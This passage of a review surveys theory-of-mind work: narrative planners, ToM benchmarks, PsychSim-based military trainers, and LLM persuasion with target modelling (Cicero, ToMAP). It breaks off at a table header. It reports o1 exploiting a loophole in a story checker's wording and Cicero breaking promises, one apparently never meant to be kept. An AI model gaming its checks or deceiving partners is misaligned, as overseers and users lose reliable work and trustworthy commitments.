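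| Bandit walks to the crossroads | Bandit | She expects to get Tom's coin. | The bandit's |
| Tom walks to the crossroads | Tom | He expects to buy medicine at the market. | Tom's, as the bandit imagines them |
| Merchant sells Tom the medicine | Merchant | She will gain a coin. | The merchant's, as the bandit imagines Tom imagining them |

The last row has three layers of belief: the bandit's, Tom's and the merchant's. The sale and the theft of the coin never happen, because the author's utility rises as soon as Tom dies and the story can end there. Both events appear only in explanations, but without them the bandit would have no reason to leave her camp.

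Without nesting, characters have beliefs about the world but none about other people's beliefs. The bandit still knows that Tom is at the cottage and that he has a coin. She can no longer work out why he would come to the crossroads, so her plan fails the fourth condition and the planner can't generate the ambush. If the cottage were unlocked, she could still set out to rob Tom at home and happen to meet him on the way. A reader would see the same three events, but the planner would have generated a chance meeting instead of an ambush.

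The fifth condition also affects how violent the story is. In Ware and Siler's original version, an armed character can steal from an unarmed one without killing anybody. Killing Tom first would then be an unnecessary step with no explanation, so the bandit would take his coin and leave him alive.

A weakness of the definition is that a character needs only one plan that could work, however unlikely it is to succeed. Suppose Tom sees the bandit waiting at the crossroads with her sword. He can still imagine walking past her, buying the medicine and coming home, so Sabre can send him into a trap he knows about. A PsychSim agent in his position would predict the bandit's response before deciding. Characters also don't act in advance to protect themselves against threats, a related problem that Shirvani and colleagues listed for future work in 2018.

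### Wrong but never unsure

Sabre's main simplification is that a character always has one definite belief about every fact. If the merchant does not believe that Tom has a coin, she believes that he has none. In logical notation, with b(c, x) meaning that character c believes x, the rule is

¬b(c, x) ↔ b(c, ¬x)

*The Sabre Narrative Planner* (Ware and Siler, 2021) gives the example of a character who believes the merchant is at the market when the merchant is in her house. Sabre can represent this false belief, but it cannot represent a character who is unsure which of the two places the merchant is in.

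Sabre saves a lot of computation by giving each character only one possible world to consider. A character who is unsure about ten independent yes-or-no facts would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and more if characters are also unsure what others are unsure about. Another planner, Ostari, represents this kind of uncertainty. Ware and Siler had the smallest example from Lovers, one of their test stories, implemented in Ostari, but Ostari ran out of memory before finding a solution.

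Characters in a Sabre story can't be uncertain about anything. Tom can go to the market because he believes the merchant has medicine, but not to find out whether she does. A detective can accuse the wrong person but can't be unsure which of two suspects is guilty, and Ware and Siler mention that murder mysteries may need uncertainty. Leaving out uncertainty is less of a problem for deception, because a successful lie leaves its victim with a definite false belief. It is more of a problem for persuasion in general, where an argument often makes somebody less sure without changing their mind.

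### How large a story Sabre can plan

Sabre builds a story forwards, one action at a time. Before adding an action, it searches from the beliefs of each character who must consent to it, looking for an explanation of the action. Those searches can start further searches for the other characters in the plan, so even short stories take a lot of computation. Ware and Siler designed Sabre for stories with two to five characters, in which a typical plan has between 4 and 12 actions.

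They tested it and two reduced versions on seven sets of problems. In one reduced version, characters had goals but knew everything, and in the other, characters had beliefs but needed no reason to act. The researchers generated every plan up to the length of Sabre's shortest solution and counted how many each version accepted. The table gives results for five of the seven sets, with averages for Lovers and Tom's story, which had several problems each.

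| Problem | Time to first solution | Solutions by Sabre's rules | Accepted with goals only | Accepted with beliefs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure | 1 millisecond | 2 | 0 | 2, plus 2 that Sabre rejects |
| Space | 6 milliseconds | 2 | 1, plus 1 that Sabre rejects | 1 |
| Hubris | 47 milliseconds | 1 | 0 | 1, plus 2 that Sabre rejects |
| Lovers | 40 minutes | 10 | 0 | 3.2, plus 50.7 that Sabre rejects |
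| Tom's story | 6.2 hours | 1 | 0 | 1, plus 13 that Sabre rejects |

Without beliefs, the planner found none of Sabre's solutions in six of the seven sets. An author therefore couldn't get those stories by generating plans for all-knowing characters and discarding the ones in which somebody knows too much. Without goals, the planner found Tom's story but also accepted 13 others in which somebody acted for no reason. Ware and Siler present the counts as a case for combining beliefs with goals, not as proof that Sabre is better than planners built for other problems.

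Six hours is far too long for a game that must respond to a player. A planner can search faster by abandoning stories in which too many actions have achieved nothing so far. Birchmeier and Ware call an action necessary if leaving it out would make a later action impossible or lower the plan's utility. They define a plan's causal width as its number of unnecessary actions. When Tom has bought the medicine and walked back as far as the crossroads, the width is 2, because neither the purchase nor the last walk has achieved anything yet. When he then walks home, both become necessary and the width falls to zero. Discarding plans above a chosen width improved Sabre's usual search throughout a set of 14 benchmark problems. The limit can't be too strict, since a planner that discarded every plan wider than 1 would never get Tom home by this route.

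Siler and Ware (2025), in *An Answer Set Encoding for Narrative Planning with Theory of Mind*, wrote Sabre's definition of a story as a set of logical rules. In answer set programming, a programmer states what a solution must look like, and a general-purpose solver searches for one. There are about 115 rules for narrative planning, fewer than the classes (separate units of code) in Sabre. A researcher who wants to add a requirement, for example that a certain event must happen during the story, may need to write only one more rule.

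The solver was usually much slower, however. The table compares the fastest settings of each system on some of the problems both could solve.

| Problem | Sabre | Answer-set version |
|---|---|---|
| Space | under 0.1 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| Jailbreak | 0.2 seconds | 15.4 seconds |
| Basketball | 2.2 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Fantasy | 0.9 seconds | 36 minutes |
| Secret agent | under 0.1 seconds | 13.5 hours |

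With default settings, the answer-set version was slightly faster on Basketball and Jailbreak. It could not solve five other problems, including Tom's story, because writing out every rule for every combination of characters, places and objects exceeded a limit in the solver.

Unlike Sabre, the answer-set version can fill in missing details of the starting situation. An author can leave open where a character or an object is, and the solver picks a starting place that makes a story possible. This generally made the search faster, because more stories became available, but some of them were poor. In a prison story that could end with the police catching the hero with contraband, the solver could place him in front of the police at the start with a smuggled weapon already in his hands, so the story ended after one action.

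### Language models as planners

A language model can write a story about Tom without anyone defining fluents or triggers. In *Can LLMs Generate Good Stories?*, Wang and Kreminski (2025) tested whether such stories hold together. They gave language models three narrative planning problems and checked the plans with an answer-set solver. In the first, a secret agent has to collect what he needs, get past guards and kill a mastermind, and the only requirement is that each step be possible. The second has to end with King Jafar married to Jasmine and the spirit of a magic lamp dead, and every deliberate action must serve an intention that the story has established. The third is a Western in which the characters' plans must conflict. Each model had 30 attempts at each problem.

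| Model | Secret agent | Aladdin | Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 0 | 2 |
| o1-mini | 28 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30 | 15 | 6 |
| o1 | 30 | 14 | 20 |

The models did well at keeping events possible. GPT-4o's score on the first problem rose from 13 to 29 when the solver checked each action and reported the result before the model chose the next one. The models found characters' intentions much harder to handle. Only o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which both reason at length before answering, solved the Aladdin problem, and they failed about half the time.

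Most of o1's failed plans for Aladdin and its larger variations were physically possible but had characters acting without a valid intention. In one, Aladdin kills the dragon because it threatens him, then takes the lamp and casts a spell, though the story gives him no reason to. The model often supplied motives from outside the plan, despite instructions not to. Wang and Kreminski suggest that it learned this from fiction, which usually leaves readers to infer why characters do things. But o1 rarely invented a path on the secret agent's map, so it could follow the rule against adding facts when the facts were about places.

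In larger versions of the Western, o1 also exploited the wording of the task. The definition of conflict allowed actions that characters intend but never carry out, and the checker didn't require these actions to be possible. Some plans therefore had characters intend to take the medicine without first walking to the shop.

All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. The study also left out characters' beliefs, so it doesn't show whether a language model could have planned the bandit's ambush. Glaive, the planner that preceded Sabre, was much faster than o1, solving the Aladdin problem in 0.06 seconds rather than about 100.

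*Narrative Planning Using LLMs as a Model of Action Believability* (Senanayake, Ware and Birchmeier, 2026) presents Halberd, a planner that searches for a story as Sabre does but uses a language model in place of the searches for explanations. At each step, the model receives the characters' goals and beliefs, the story so far and every possible next action. It selects the actions that make sense for the characters who would take them, and Halberd ignores the rest.

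The researchers asked for 25 stories in five settings. Sabre, in a newer version than the one tested in 2021, produced all of them in three hours after examining about 7.4 million partial stories. Halberd examined only about 4,000 to 5,000, but it had to call the language model for each one. On the same machine, Halberd's fastest version took almost five hours and its slowest took 65. Halberd also failed to produce three to five of the stories, depending on the model. If the model rejects an action that the plot requires, the planner may never reach the ending.

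Senanayake and colleagues then checked whether Sabre could find explanations for the actions in Halberd's stories. Sabre explained 70% to 73% of the actions with three of the models, and 85% with GPT-OSS, the only one that reasoned before answering. For the other three models, the share was lowest in Tom's story, at 38%, 50% and 55%, compared with 81% for GPT-OSS.

Disagreeing with Sabre is not necessarily a fault, so the researchers also asked people to judge the stories. Readers marked 21% of the actions in Sabre's stories and 32% of those in Halberd's as not making sense, but they agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance, so both figures are unreliable. When other readers chose between a story from each planner, 90 preferred Sabre's and 89 preferred Halberd's. Preferences varied widely between settings. Readers preferred Sabre's basketball mysteries by 32 to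 12, and Halberd's stories about lovers who lie and give gifts by 31 to 12. A formal explanation guarantees that a character has a reason to act, but readers may not find the reason convincing or even notice it.

### Stories that come with an answer key

A program that tracks every character's beliefs can also write questions about those beliefs and mark the answers. In 2017, Shirvani and colleagues used their model this way to see whether human readers' answers matched the model's. The same method can test a language model, which can't have memorised the stories because software can generate new ones without limit.

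*Explore Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach in a program called ExploreToM. Its stories consist of simple actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling somebody a secret, and the program records who knows about each one. It searches for combinations of actions that lead a particular language model to answer questions incorrectly, and another step turns the list of actions into more natural prose. On some sets of these stories, GPT-4o answered 9% of questions correctly, and Llama 3.1 70B answered none. Because the program searched for failures, these scores show that the models had serious weak spots, but they don't measure how often the models would fail on ordinary stories.

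The stories can also be used to train language models, and doing so raised one model's accuracy by 27 percentage points on ToMi, an older test with stories like the one about Sally's marble. In both sets of stories, people move objects and leave rooms, so the gain may not extend to very different situations.

In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on theory-of-mind questions by rewarding correct answers. A model with 7 billion parameters learned to write out who believed what before answering. Models with 3 billion or fewer also became more accurate, but their written reasoning shrank to almost nothing.

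## Simulated characters that train people in social skills

ExploreToM can grade a language model's answers because it records what every character knows. Training simulations need similar records to explain to a learner why a conversation went wrong. Their characters should also react for reasons the learner could have worked out at the time.

Human role-players can do both, and business and law schools use them to teach negotiation. But Kim, Hill and colleagues (2009) point out in *BiLAT* that such a course can take only a limited number of students at a time, and that its quality depends on the role-player's skill. In the 2000s, the US military funded training systems that used simulated characters instead. Three of them, the Tactical Language Training System, BiLAT and UrbanSim, use PsychSim, each for a different purpose.

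### One question in a café

In the Tactical Language Training System, the learner plays an army sergeant who walks into a village café, and speaks Arabic aloud to the characters there. If the learner asks an old man who the most important official in town is, a speech recogniser identifies the sentence, and the software converts it into a speech act, a label for what the remark does. The label here is `student-enquiry-to-oldman-about-name-of-leader`. The characters react to the label, so two phrasings with the same label have the same effect on them.

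The speech act then changes the numbers that each character keeps track of. Some measure progress towards a goal, such as the young man's safety, which starts at 0.5 and can rise to 1. Others record events, such as whether he still has a greeting to return. Because the sergeant has asked a sensitive question without introducing himself, the young man's arousal rises. This number helps determine who speaks next. The young man takes the turn from the old man, tells him to slow down, and asks the sergeant, "Who are you?"

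The young man chooses his words by looking ahead through two more of his own turns. He assumes that other people look ahead too, whereas the bully in the 2004 classroom assumed that they mostly followed fixed rules.

The sergeant says they are Americans, which does little to reassure the young man. When he asks if they are CIA, the sergeant says they are from the army's Special Forces. The young man helps visitors who introduce themselves first, but when Si and colleagues tried other ways of behaving, the locals stopped cooperating after any serious lapse in politeness.

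A learner can work out what the young man wants from his questions, which are all about who the visitors are. He cares far more about safety than social norms, while the old man, who stays silent during this exchange, weighs the two equally. A second paper on the software behind the café, Si, Marsella and Pynadath's *THESPIAN An Architecture for Interactive Pedagogical Drama* (2005), adds that the software can encode teaching goals and measure how well a drama meets them.

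### Bargaining with a hospital administrator

BiLAT, a game about negotiating across cultures, sends a US Army officer to an unnamed Iraqi town. In one scenario, the doctors at the hospital feel unsafe and supplies are going missing. The student does research, meets one of the people involved, reviews the meeting with an automated tutor, and then prepares for the next one. Research unlocks new things to say and do. For instance, a student who learns that someone enjoys fine tea can bring him some.

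In the meeting, the student picks from a menu of 30 to 60 actions, some of them bad ideas. Fixed rules determine the character's reaction. Each action changes his trust in the student by an amount that depends on whether the action suits the culture, the topic and the stage of the meeting. His wealth, power, religious beliefs and existing trust also matter, as do the student's preparation and a little chance. He won't discuss business until he trusts the student enough, and a meter on the screen shows his current level of trust.

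The rules can take earlier meetings into account. If the student first talks to Na'eema, a doctor at the hospital, her boss Aziz feels passed over and assumes the student is responding to "the hysterics of one of my doctors". A student with good manners can still win him over. The simulation can produce Aziz's resentment from a record of the earlier meeting and a rule for how he reacts to it, without a model of the student's mind.

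PsychSim takes over when the two sides begin to exchange offers. The character then uses a model of the student to predict counteroffers and to judge whether the student will keep a promise. He cares about his own satisfaction with the deal and, to some extent, the student's. Each gain adds less to his satisfaction than the one before.

An example with invented numbers shows how this produces different bargaining styles. Suppose satisfaction is the square root of what a person gets from the deal. So far the character has 4 and the student has 1, and the character can either demand another 3 for himself or offer 3 to the student. The demand would raise his own satisfaction by √7 − √4 ≈ 0.65, and the offer would raise the student's by √4 − √1 = 1. A character who gives each person's satisfaction a weight of 0.5 values the demand at 0.32 and the offer at 0.50, so he makes the offer. A hard bargainer,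 who gives his own satisfaction a weight of 0.7 and the student's 0.3, values them at 0.45 and 0.30, so he makes the demand. If the student keeps giving in, he will make three such demands before he makes an offer.

The tutor explains meetings using links that the game's writers made between each action and the lessons it follows or breaks, such as starting with small talk or helping the other person save face. It doesn't use PsychSim's models for this. After the meeting, the tutor finds the action that did the most damage, groups it with others related to the same lesson, and replays them. It may then ask the student a multiple-choice question about why the character took offence. During the meeting, a coach gives hints, frequently at first and then less often.

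### Ninety-two agents and a city

UrbanSim trains army commanders to stabilise a city after the main fighting is over. Each turn represents a day, and the commander orders several units to do tasks such as patrolling a neighbourhood or repairing a building. McAlinden, Pynadath and Hill report in *UrbanSim* that the standard scenario has 92 PsychSim agents with more than 1,400 features between them. A commander can choose from about 1,000 actions each turn, and the agents have about 1,100 possible responses.

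Models of other minds have a larger role here than in BiLAT, because they drive the whole population. But some of the agents represent tribes, districts or even buildings, which have no minds to model. Treating a tribe as one agent saves computation but hides disagreements within the tribe.

PsychSim also records how one event leads to another, so that it can explain side effects to the commander. For example, a raid might catch an insurgent but anger his tribe, whose leader then stops working with the police, and security falls. The record lets the commander trace the fall in security to the raid, when he might otherwise conclude that he needed more raids.

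The agents behaved plausibly, but their behavior did not always teach what the instructors wanted. McAlinden and colleagues therefore added a story engine, which launches events that former commanders had experienced. For instance, if agents kill a police officer, the engine can start a storyline in which the commander investigates the death with the police chief. Story generators use the same compromise between free characters and a planned plot.

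### What the trainees learned

Johnson and Valente report in *Tactical Language and Culture Training Systems* that more than 20,000 people have taken the courses that grew out of the café project, and the army has used UrbanSim in several of its schools since 2009. Use on that scale shows that organisations found the software practical, but people can use and enjoy training software without learning much from it.

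Durlach, Wansbury and Wilkinson, in *Cultural Awareness and Negotiation Skills Training*, measured what 31 soldiers learned from a day with BiLAT in December 2007. The soldiers had a one-hour briefing, practised in pairs for 90 minutes, and later played a new scenario alone for another 90 minutes. Before and after, they took a written test that described nine situations and asked them to rate possible responses from 0 to 10. In one situation, an officer wants an Iraqi leader to tell him about insurgents, and soldiers rated the idea of pressuring the leader if he didn't answer immediately. Each soldier's score was the correlation between their ratings and those of four experts, so 1 meant perfect agreement.

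| What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Opinion of the training | Median rating of 6 out of 7 |
| Trust earned from the same character, first and last meeting | Rose from 10.3 to 12.8, on a scale from −5 to 15 |
| Agreements reached in the solo scenario | 15 soldiers reached both agreements with the first character, and one of them did so with the second |
| Written test, before and after | Average rose from 0.62 to 0.76 |

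The rise in trust shows that soldiers got better at the game, and the written test suggests they learned something they could use outside it. Only soldiers with no negotiating experience improved significantly on the test. The 11 experienced soldiers started with higher scores, which is some evidence that the test measures a real skill.

However, the study had no control group, so soldiers may have scored higher because they had seen the test before, because of the briefing, or because staff helped some of them during the solo session. They took the second test immediately afterwards, so the study did not measure how much they would remember a month later. The researchers also chose test questions to cover the lessons the game teaches.

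A smaller study, *A Comparison of Training Outcomes from a Simulated Learning Environment and Traditional Classroom* (Cahoon, Surface and colleagues, 2011), did compare Tactical Iraqi, one of the courses that Johnson and Valente describe, with an equivalent class. Both groups improved their Arabic, with the software users becoming more confident about listening and the classroom students about speaking. But only 18 Marines took part, far too few to establish that the two methods work equally well.

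The evidence about real situations comes from a Marine battalion that went to Ramadi in 2007. Two Marines from every squad had trained with Tactical Iraqi in two-hour sessions twice a week. *Tactical Iraqi Language and Culture Training Systems* (Yates, 2011) reports their survey answers after they returned, along with comments from their officers. One Marine said he talked to civilians on patrol without an interpreter 60% of the time. A company commander credited the trained Marines with finding wanted men by chatting to neighbours.

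These accounts make it likely that some Marines used what they had learned, but they don't show how much the software contributed, because the survey had no comparison group and the Marines also learned Arabic from Iraqis. One said the course helped for the first month, until he had picked up more from the soldiers and police he worked with. Another had also taken a week-long class with an interpreter and thought the class was probably more effective. Yates also notes that the battalion was the first in the Marine infantry to come home from Iraq without losing anyone, but casualties depend on many things besides language training.

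None of these studies isolates the effect of theory of mind. The soldiers who used BiLAT spent much of their time in conversations that ran on fixed rules, and the trust meter belongs to that part of the game. To find out whether PsychSim helped, researchers would have to compare BiLAT with a version in which a simple rule made the offers. The survey of Marines has the same limitation, since vocabulary and pronunciation practice could have produced every benefit the Marines described.

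### An adviser that models the team

An agent can also model trainees in order to help them. Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Player and Team Models in a Minecraft Search-and-Rescue Task*, designed an adviser called ATOMIC for teams of three people who look for disaster victims in the video game Minecraft. ATOMIC receives measurements from other programs, such as how evenly the players share the talking, how long they stand idle and whether they respond to one another's requests. It also gets the results of a questionnaire the players filled in beforehand, but it doesn't follow the rescue itself.

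ATOMIC uses these to estimate five things it cannot measure directly, including how well the team coordinates and how well it copes with stress. For instance, if the questionnaire shows that players are anxious, ATOMIC lowers its estimate of how well they will cope. It can then send one of seven kinds of chat message, for example to congratulate someone who has brought a victim to the treatment area or to suggest helping a player who is waiting on at least five requests.

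Each message takes up some of the players' attention, so ATOMIC subtracts a penalty for sending it. Suppose better coordination is worth 1, a reminder raises its chance from 0.1 to 0.7, and the penalty is 0.2. The reminder is then worth 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 and silence is worth 0.1, so ATOMIC sends the reminder. With a penalty of 0.7, the reminder would be worth 0, so ATOMIC would not send it.

Pynadath and colleagues set the strengths of these effects by hand, with "significant guesswork". They also assumed that no message ever makes teamwork worse, although a badly timed reminder might well do so. Only five teams had played with ATOMIC when they described it, too few to judge whether it helped. In early data, teams with a human adviser did not perform significantly better than teams without one, which made the researchers more cautious about what their software could achieve.

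ATOMIC's model of other minds is also much simpler than the one in the marble story. It estimates how well a team coordinates, but not what each player believes about the building. If a player heads for a room because she wrongly believes a victim is still there, ATOMIC can't tell her that somebody has already rescued him.

### Practising theory of mind itself

The trainers described so far teach language, negotiation or command. Feng, Carstensdottir and colleagues (2016), in *An Active Analysis and Crowd Sourced Approach to Social Training*, wanted to train theory of mind directly, because adults have the ability but often fail to use it. They borrowed a rehearsal method from the Russian theatre director Konstantin Stanislavsky. Actors improvise a short scene, discuss what each character believed and wanted, and play the scene again with a different motive or role.

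In one example, the learner plays a reporter who wants to see a police chief but has to get past a guard. A director can secretly give the guard a new motive before each attempt, so that the approach that worked last time fails. The learner then has to work out what has changed in the guard's mind.

Such a scene needs far more material than one team can easily write, so Feng and colleagues collected 108 versions of it from people they paid online. Other workers then labelled how each action in three of these versions was meant to change somebody's beliefs, goals or feelings. When the reporter dresses up as a postman, for example, 55% labelled this as an attempt to change the guard's belief that she is probably a reporter. Software could use such labels to explain after the scene why a trick worked. The researchers had not yet built the automated director, so they tested their method of collecting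 material, not whether anybody learned from the scene.

Many of the tactics people came up with were dishonest. Reporters bribed the guard, flirted with him, and told him that his mother was in hospital. Practising such scenes may make learners better at both spotting tricks and using them.

### Characters that can talk about anything

BiLAT's designers considered letting students speak freely but were short of time and settled for a menu. A language model can answer whatever a student says, and developers now use them to play negotiating partners, patients, counselling clients and pupils. This removes a weakness of the older trainers, because a menu lets a student recognise a good reply without having to think of it.

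It also brings back the problem of characters that have information they shouldn't. Suppose a trainee doctor is practising how to tell a patient that he has cancer, and the prompt for the simulated patient includes the diagnosis. If the model leaks secrets as readily as most of the open-weight models that Zhang tested, the patient may talk about his cancer before the doctor has mentioned it. Leaving the diagnosis out of the prompt until the doctor has said it should prevent this, as the same fix worked in Zhang's experiments.

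A trainer also has to judge how the learner did. It can ask the simulated client whether it felt understood, but human annotators often disagreed with such judgments when Yang and colleagues checked them. Explanations are also less reliable from a language model than from PsychSim, which can explain a character's choice from the calculation that produced it. A language model can write a fluent account of why the patient stopped cooperating, but nothing guarantees that the account matches what produced the patient's reply.

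One way around this is to have conventional software record what the patient knows and how far he trusts the doctor, and have the language model put his reactions into words. This would also allow a fairer test than the military trainers had. Researchers could randomly assign learners to practise with the simulated patient, to practise with the same patient without the record, or to take ordinary lessons. A few weeks later, every learner would talk to a human actor who did not know which training they had received. The difference between the first two groups would measure what the explicit model of the patient's mind had added.

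### Learning the wrong lesson

A training system can teach something false as effectively as something true. If its characters are caricatures, learners will get good marks for dealing with caricatures. The danger is greatest with foreign cultures, because a learner who has never met an Iraqi administrator cannot tell whether Aziz behaves like one.

BiLAT gives some grounds for this worry. Kim and colleagues write that they did not want to reduce culture to a set of rules, but the game scores students by rules, such as greeting people in Arabic and waiting for the host to bring up business. Its scenarios come from situations that American soldiers reported, so they reflect what those soldiers noticed and how they understood it. The written test has a similar limit. It measures agreement with four experts, on questions chosen partly because the experts agreed about them, so a soldier with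 a perfect score could still misread the Iraqis he meets.

McAlinden and colleagues reply that UrbanSim did not need an accurate, validated model of a society, because its purpose is to teach critical thinking. That is a good defence of general lessons, such as that a raid can have unintended consequences, but a weaker one of the details, which came from experts on Iraqi and Afghan culture and which a commander may well remember as facts. The explanations could make this worse, since a wrong prediction is more convincing when it comes with a clear chain of causes.

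Another way to avoid teaching stereotypes is to make characters from the same culture differ. In BiLAT, secular characters talk freely about religion, while a devout one is troubled by the subject, and one character refuses to agree to anything at a first meeting, however well the student negotiates. The café scenario goes further by giving two men who live in the same town the same three goals but weighting them differently. This gives the learner a reason to attribute the young man's suspicion to his fear for the town's safety rather than to his being an Arab.

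Designers could also get their material from the people they want to portray. Northeastern University's *Narrative-Based Training Simulations Using Theory of Mind*, the project behind the guard and the reporter, suggests recruiting online workers from the relevant culture. They would know things outsiders don't, although people can write stereotypes of their own culture too, especially for a foreign audience. Designers could check a character more directly by showing people from that culture a student's actions, asking how they would react, and comparing their answers with the character's behaviour. If Aziz turns out to take offence too quickly, an explicit model makes the error easier to fix because the designer can change the rule responsible.

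Even a poor model may do little harm if learners treat it as a first guess. The Marine who learned more from Iraqis after his first month in Ramadi could correct whatever the software got wrong. One of his battalion's company commanders saw Iraqis push away an electronic phrase translator because they preferred to communicate with the Marines by gesture. The accuracy of a simulated mayor matters much more for an officer who will meet the real mayor only once, because he has no chance to correct the software's mistakes.

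## Language models trained to persuade with a model of the target

In BiLAT and UrbanSim, people practise on simulated characters. Language models can also learn to persuade this way. One model argues, another plays the target, and training reinforces the arguments that work. The persuader doesn't need an explicit estimate of what its target thinks, but several research groups have added one to test whether it makes the persuader more effective.

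### Cicero's plans for itself and its partner

An early example is Cicero, which Meta built in 2022 to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory. Each turn, players negotiate privately in pairs and then all move at once, and they don't have to keep their promises. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes Cicero's two main parts, a planner that chooses moves and a language model with 2.7 billion parameters that writes messages.

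The planner gives the language model an "intent", which consists of the moves Cicero plans for itself and for its partner. Cicero chooses the partner's moves by ruling out those the partner is unlikely to make and picking whichever of the rest is best for Cicero. If the intent has Cicero moving into Bulgaria with the partner's help, the language model writes a request for that help.

Cicero predicts other players by combining what people tend to do after such a conversation with what would benefit the player. At each step of the calculation, the predicted probability of action a is

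P(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

where τ(a) is how often human players would choose a, Q(a) is how good it is for the player, and a larger λ gives more weight to human habits. Suppose England promises to withdraw a fleet, and people who promise this keep their word 80% of the time. If attacking would be worth 0.3 more to England, the predicted chance of an attack rises from 20% to 25% with λ at 1, and to 53% with λ at 0.2. Cicero never decides separately whether the promise is a lie.

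In 40 online games, Cicero averaged a score of 25.8%, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. But a player can win at Diplomacy through good tactics alone. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports 24 more games in which people wrote down their planned moves before negotiating. An attempt at persuasion counted as successful if the target then made a suggested move it had not planned.

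| Persuader | Success with people | Success with Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| People | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games despite being half as persuasive as the people it beat. This comparison is approximate because the software that identified persuasion attempts made some mistakes. In separate games between copies of Cicero, the most useful form of communication gained a player about 0.2 supply centres (the territories that count as points), while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

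Bakhtin and colleagues call Cicero's messages "largely honest", but *AI Deception* (2023) documents promises that Cicero broke, including one that it apparently never meant to keep. Cicero recalculated its plan after every message, so a later plan could contradict an earlier promise. Wongkamjan and colleagues detected broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and in 1.2% to 1.5% of the messages people sent. However, only about half of the cases their software flagged were real.

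Cicero models its partner's moves in the current turn, but not how a message might affect their relationship later in the game. Opinions are also harder to model than moves, because the rules of Diplomacy list every legal move and there is no comparable list of what someone might think about the minimum wage.

### Which mental states language models can read

*PersuasiveToM* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can follow such opinions through a conversation. The models answered multiple-choice questions about both characters in each of 525 written dialogues. In one dialogue, Bob wants Alice to join a tour of a botanical garden, but Alice would rather go shopping. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-4o, the strongest model overall, with and without an instruction to reason step by step.

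| Question | Guessing | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, step by step | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the persuader want? | 50 | 99 | 97 | 100 |
| What does the target want at this point? | 33 | 50 | 69 | 85 |
| What does the persuader think the target's attitude is? | 25 | 89 | 84 | 92 |
| What does the target think the persuader's attitude is? | 25 | 80 | 84 | 88 |
| What is the persuader trying to do with this remark? | 17 | 46 | 46 | 78 |
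| What does the target intend by this remark? | 25 | 89 | 88 | 95 |
| Which strategy will the persuader use next? | 25 | 73 | 77 | 87 |

Bob wants the same thing throughout, so his desire is easy to identify. Alice's desire changes, and the models made most of their mistakes about it in the middle of the dialogue, when she was wavering. GPT-4o answered every question about the target's desires correctly in only 19% of dialogues, compared with 61% for people. Reasoning step by step raised its accuracy on single questions but lowered the share of dialogues it got entirely right to 7%.

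The models also misclassify the persuader's tactics, often labeling a remark as an attempt to make the target feel accepted through concessions or benefits. Yu and colleagues suspect that training for politeness caused this bias.

All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The human scores come from three graduate students, and a language model helped to label the correct answers. GPT-4 wrote the dialogues, playing both sides at once, which can produce unrealistic targets. *Persuasion Should Be Double-Blind* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a target who likes popular attractions but suddenly complains about crowds, because the persuader's secret plan to recommend quieter places has leaked to the target.

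In the collection that Yu and colleagues used, 79% of dialogues passed an automated check for such leaks, compared with 98% of real conversations about giving to charity. Zhang and colleagues then had separate agents play the persuader and the target, with neither able to see the other's instructions, and 96% of the resulting dialogues passed.

### How ToMAP estimates what the target thinks

A persuader most needs to know how the target's attitude is changing, which is also what the models in *PersuasiveToM* found hard to read. Han, Liu and You (2026), in *ToMAP*, trained a separate network to estimate it. Their persuader is a language model with only 3 billion parameters, either Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.2. During training, the target is Qwen2.5-7B, with instructions to start out opposed to the persuader's claim. Each side speaks three times, and every turn follows the same steps:

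1. The persuader model lists reasons for holding the opposite view, and the system keeps three of them as likely objections.
2. An encoder turns the conversation and each objection into lists of numbers. A small network uses these to predict how far the target agrees with the objection, on a five-point scale.
3. The system adds the objections and the predicted levels of agreement to the persuader's prompt.
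4. The persuader writes a private plan and then an argument, and the target replies.
5. The system asks the target how far it now agrees with the claim and with its opposite, and calculates the reward.

In one debate about the US vice-presidency, the prompt listed the target's agreement as 8 out of 8 for the point that vice-presidents support the president and represent the country, but only 4 out of 8 for the value of their tie-breaking vote in the Senate.

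Han and colleagues trained the small network on about 25,000 examples from earlier conversations in which they had asked the target directly for its attitude. The network predicted the exact level of the target's attitude 60% of the time. On the same task, GPT-4o was right 40% of the time and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model 22%, barely better than guessing.

The reward uses the target's answers to both questions because language models sometimes agree with a statement and also with its opposite. If s(Q) is agreement with the claim and s(¬Q) is agreement with its opposite, each from 0 to 4, the target's overall agreement is

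S = 0.5 + (s(Q) − s(¬Q))/8

When agreement rises from S₀ to S₁, the reward is (S₁ − S₀)/(1 − S₀), the share of the remaining disagreement that the argument removed. When it falls, the reward is (S₁ − S₀)/S₀, which is negative. Suppose the target answers 1 (partly disagree) to the claim and 4 (fully agree) to its opposite, so S is 0.125. If the next argument changes the answers to 2 and 3, S rises to 0.375 and the reward is 0.25/0.875 ≈ 0.29. The same increase from 0.625 to 0.875 would earn 0.25/0.375 ≈ 0.67, because Han and colleagues consider it harder to win over a target that already mostly agrees. Small extra terms discourage repetition and overly long arguments.

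Each turn receives its own reward, based on the target's attitude right after it replies. A question that helps the persuader learn what the target thinks therefore receives no reward unless it also changes the target's mind immediately. ToMAP learns to use an estimate of the target's attitude, but this reward does little to encourage it to seek information.

### What the estimate adds

Han and colleagues compared ToMAP with the same models before training and after ordinary reinforcement learning, which used the same reward but gave the persuader no information about the target. They tested each version on three collections of debate topics. The table shows the average rise in the target's agreement, in percentage points. Only the first target took part in training.

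| Persuader | Target: Qwen2.5-7B | Target: Llama 3.1 8B | Target: Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
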